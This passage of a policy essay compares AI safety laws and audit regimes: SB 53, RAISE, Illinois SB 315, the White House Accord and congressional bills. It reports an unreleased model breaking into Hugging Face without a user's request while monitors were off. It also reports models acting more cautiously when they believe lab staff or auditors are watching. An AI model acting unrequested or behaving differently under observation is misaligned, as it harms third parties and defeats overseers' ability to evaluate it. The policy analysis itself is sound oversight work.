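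State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, an earlier Wiener bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. That requirement fits the break-in better, though OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk had risen. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) points out that SB 1047 would also have required audits and created a dedicated regulatory board.

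A law meant to warn the state about coming dangers needs reports of near-misses, and SB 53 collects very few. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone has died.

### Trust, but verify

The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto. It recommended "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains this approach as an answer to a dilemma. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but people may get hurt while lawmakers wait for proof. SB 53 therefore relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies are then supposed to check the companies'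 claims, and what they learn should inform later laws.

Singer and colleagues call California's SB 53 a first step and name three gaps. The state needs more and better organisations to evaluate models, and it needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also has no answer yet to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research and so improve much faster than overseers can follow.

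Several of the writers have worked on the subject in more than one role. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the 2025 report, has since joined Anthropic, and another writer now works for the Office of Emergency Services. They are well placed to see what is missing, but they are not neutral about whether the basic approach is right.

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI, a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, argues that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so the Attorney General has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The statute supports this reading, since it lets the Office of Emergency Services review the reports that companies send but gives it no power to inspect their systems or interview their staff. Newsom himself said the law "does a little, not enough".

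Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* reports that California legislators voted for a bill to create independent verification bodies that would examine safety claims under a voluntary scheme. On 18 November, Governor Newsom's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

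### New York's deadlines and Illinois' audits

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 but gives large developers less time to report incidents. According to Hochul's office, they have 72 hours after determining that an incident has happened, instead of 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an AI oversight office within the Department of Financial Services. Because the department already supervises banks and insurers, it may question developers more closely than California's emergency agency, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

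Illinois went further with SB 315. In *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, Edinger (2026) reports that the law requires annual independent third-party audits of frontier developers' safety practices. An auditor in Illinois could check a company's description of its practices against what it does, while California relies on the company to describe them accurately.

How much a mandatory audit adds depends on what the auditor has to examine. New York City's hiring law also requires independent audits, and one auditor tested a tool on randomly generated scores. An AI developer could meet a loosely worded requirement with an auditor who reads its policies but never looks at its logs.

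### Which models the 10²⁶ line covers

SB 53's definition of a frontier model may already be out of date. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to train.

Different counting methods do not explain the shortfall. SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the company's figure also includes reinforcement learning.

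Anthropic almost certainly remains a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough to qualify and Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of its models. But nearly all of the duties apply to individual models.

| | Large developer's model above 10²⁶ | Same developer's model below 10²⁶ | Company with no model above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Must cover it | Need not cover it | None required |
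| Risk summary at release | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Incident report | Required | Encouraged | Not required |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Required | Not required | Not required |
| SB 53 protection for safety staff who report a catastrophic danger | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases now fall in the middle column. The whistleblower rules apply more broadly than the others because they define catastrophic risk in terms of any general-purpose model. Anthropic publishes safety information about smaller models anyway, so its customers may notice no difference, but it could stop publishing that information without breaking SB 53.

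Worryingly, SB 53 places no duties on a company that trains one model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, even if the company earns billions and the model matches one of Anthropic's best.

The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so more models will fall outside it as training methods improve. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, supposes that Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods get the same result with a third as many. An equally capable model would then take 10²⁶ operations, and the law would not cover it. The starting figure is a guess, but the same reasoning applies to any fixed threshold as training becomes more efficient.

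Counting computation still makes sense because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. But outsiders can't easily check the number. Kaplan reports that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, so people outside Anthropic probably thought SB 53 covered models that it doesn't. As with New York City's hiring software, when a document is missing, the public can't tell whether the company has broken the law or is exempt.

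SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. It can only make recommendations, so the current definitions stay in force until the legislature changes them.

The EU's threshold, at 10²⁵, is ten times lower than California's and covers models that California's misses. Efficiency gains will eventually make it less effective too. A more durable rule would cover all the general-purpose models of any large developer that has trained a model near the frontier, with less paperwork for the weak ones. Regulators would still need some measure of "near the frontier". One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that it misses abilities a model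 gains during reinforcement learning, so a legal limit based on loss could push companies to do more of their training at that stage.

### The White House Accord

Six companies have also made promises to the federal government. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but it set no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

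| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board check that it is keeping its promises |

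The companies had four weeks to hire an auditor, but the auditor had no deadline for finishing. The promises also don't specify a standard for the audit, so a company could meet the four-week deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review.

The accord is voluntary and sets no legal penalty for missing a deadline. Companies that want government contracts may still care about publicity and the administration's displeasure. California's SB 53 also gives the promises a little indirect force, because it forbids frontier developers to make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company could therefore face a state penalty for falsely claiming that its safeguards had been audited, but not for openly abandoning the audit.

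### What a real audit needs

Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing whole companies as well as their models. The auditor would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and whether it follows its own policies, the law and best practice. The audit should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

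The auditor needs access to model internals, training processes, governance records, staff, and figures on how the company allocates computing power. Companies can protect the most sensitive material by showing it on site to a few members of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public might get a summary, while the board and sometimes a regulator get the full report.

An auditor can be a separate company and still depend on the developer it audits. To limit that dependence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want research into ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the companies being audited.

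Because audits differ so much in depth, four AI Assurance Levels have been proposed to show how much confidence to place in an audit's result. At level 1, the best of current practice, the auditor mostly assesses a particular system and still relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the company. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

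If a company claims to monitor all its internal agents, a level 1 auditor might review the company's description and test one of the monitors. A level 2 auditor might interview the people who receive the alerts and compare a sample of agent sessions with the monitoring logs. A level 4 auditor would have to be able to detect a group of agents that the company had deliberately left out of the records. Anthropic's own search for break-ins missed a set of transcripts even though no deception was involved, which suggests how hard that would be.

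Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed used interviews and unpublished data, so its access was close to level 2, but it covered one question rather than the whole company. If a law or an accord requires "an audit" without stating a level, it lets the company choose how much the auditor will take on trust.

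An audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include its assumptions and expire automatically when they no longer hold. If an auditor approved a company's monitoring on the assumption that agents had no internet access, the approval would lapse when the company gave them access.

### Too few auditors

Demand for AI audits is growing faster than the methods for doing them. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits compulsory, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

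Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team. An audit team can't audit reinforcement learning, for example, if none of its members understand it. He also thinks auditors need to talk to staff more than they need documents, because even a million files are useless if nobody explains them.

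By a rough calculation, auditing the accord's six signatories once would occupy roughly METR's entire staff for a year. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took about 28 person-weeks. If a full audit covered ten questions of that size, six audits would take 1,680 person-weeks, or about 35 people working for a year. Other evaluators exist, and large consulting firms could supply more people, but both would compete with developers for the same small group of specialists.

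Even a well-staffed team may not see how a model normally behaves. In August 2026, the research lab Transluce reported that frontier models respond differently depending on who they think they are talking to. The differences were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for AI lab employees. Auditors who test a model from a company account could therefore see more caution than other users do. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that newer models no longer do this, and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

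Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors and creating a body to inspect them, modelled on the one Congress set up in 2002 to oversee accounting firms after the Enron scandal. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* also compares AI auditors to accounting firms. Accounting is a useful goal for AI auditing, but accountants had detailed standards and a large trained workforce long before 2002, and still missed Enron's fraud. AI auditing has to build its standards, workforce and supervision at the same time.

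### The fight over compulsory oversight

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants Congress to make much of this compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could also block risky training runs, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he argues that overseers need time to examine each model before it speeds up work on its successor.

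David Sacks accuses the AI industry's leaders of regulatory capture, meaning that they are shaping the rules to suit themselves. He objects in particular to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations, arguing that the cost would fall on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an edge (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). In a post, he accepts that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but warns that a bill written by Anthropic would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

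The worry about cost is fair. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 10% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million and 0.05% for one that earns $10 billion. But a revenue test like SB 53's would solve most of this problem by exempting the smaller company, no matter what models it trains.

Sacks's other argument is weaker. He puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, but Kaplan's figures show that models well below that level have advanced the frontier. A threshold of 10²⁷ would exempt most of the Claude models released in 2026. Kaplan works for Anthropic, which Sacks accuses of writing rules in its own favour, yet his disclosure shows that California's existing threshold exempts many of Anthropic's models. It would be surprising for him to reveal this if the company's aim were to burden only its competitors.

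AEI, a generally pro-market think tank, defends disclosure as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. According to Stanford Law School's analysis, however, disclosing intentions doesn't show that a company can carry them out. The Hugging Face break-in supports Stanford's view, because OpenAI had a published safety policy and monitoring tools but wasn't running the monitors on the tests that went wrong.

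Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, much as California requires permits for driverless cars. This requirement would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, because that model was unreleased.

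The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to addressing the problems of 2026. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies who, unlike METR, would not need the company's invitation. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so a victim like Hugging Face would have a clearer claim. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed the Act in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028.
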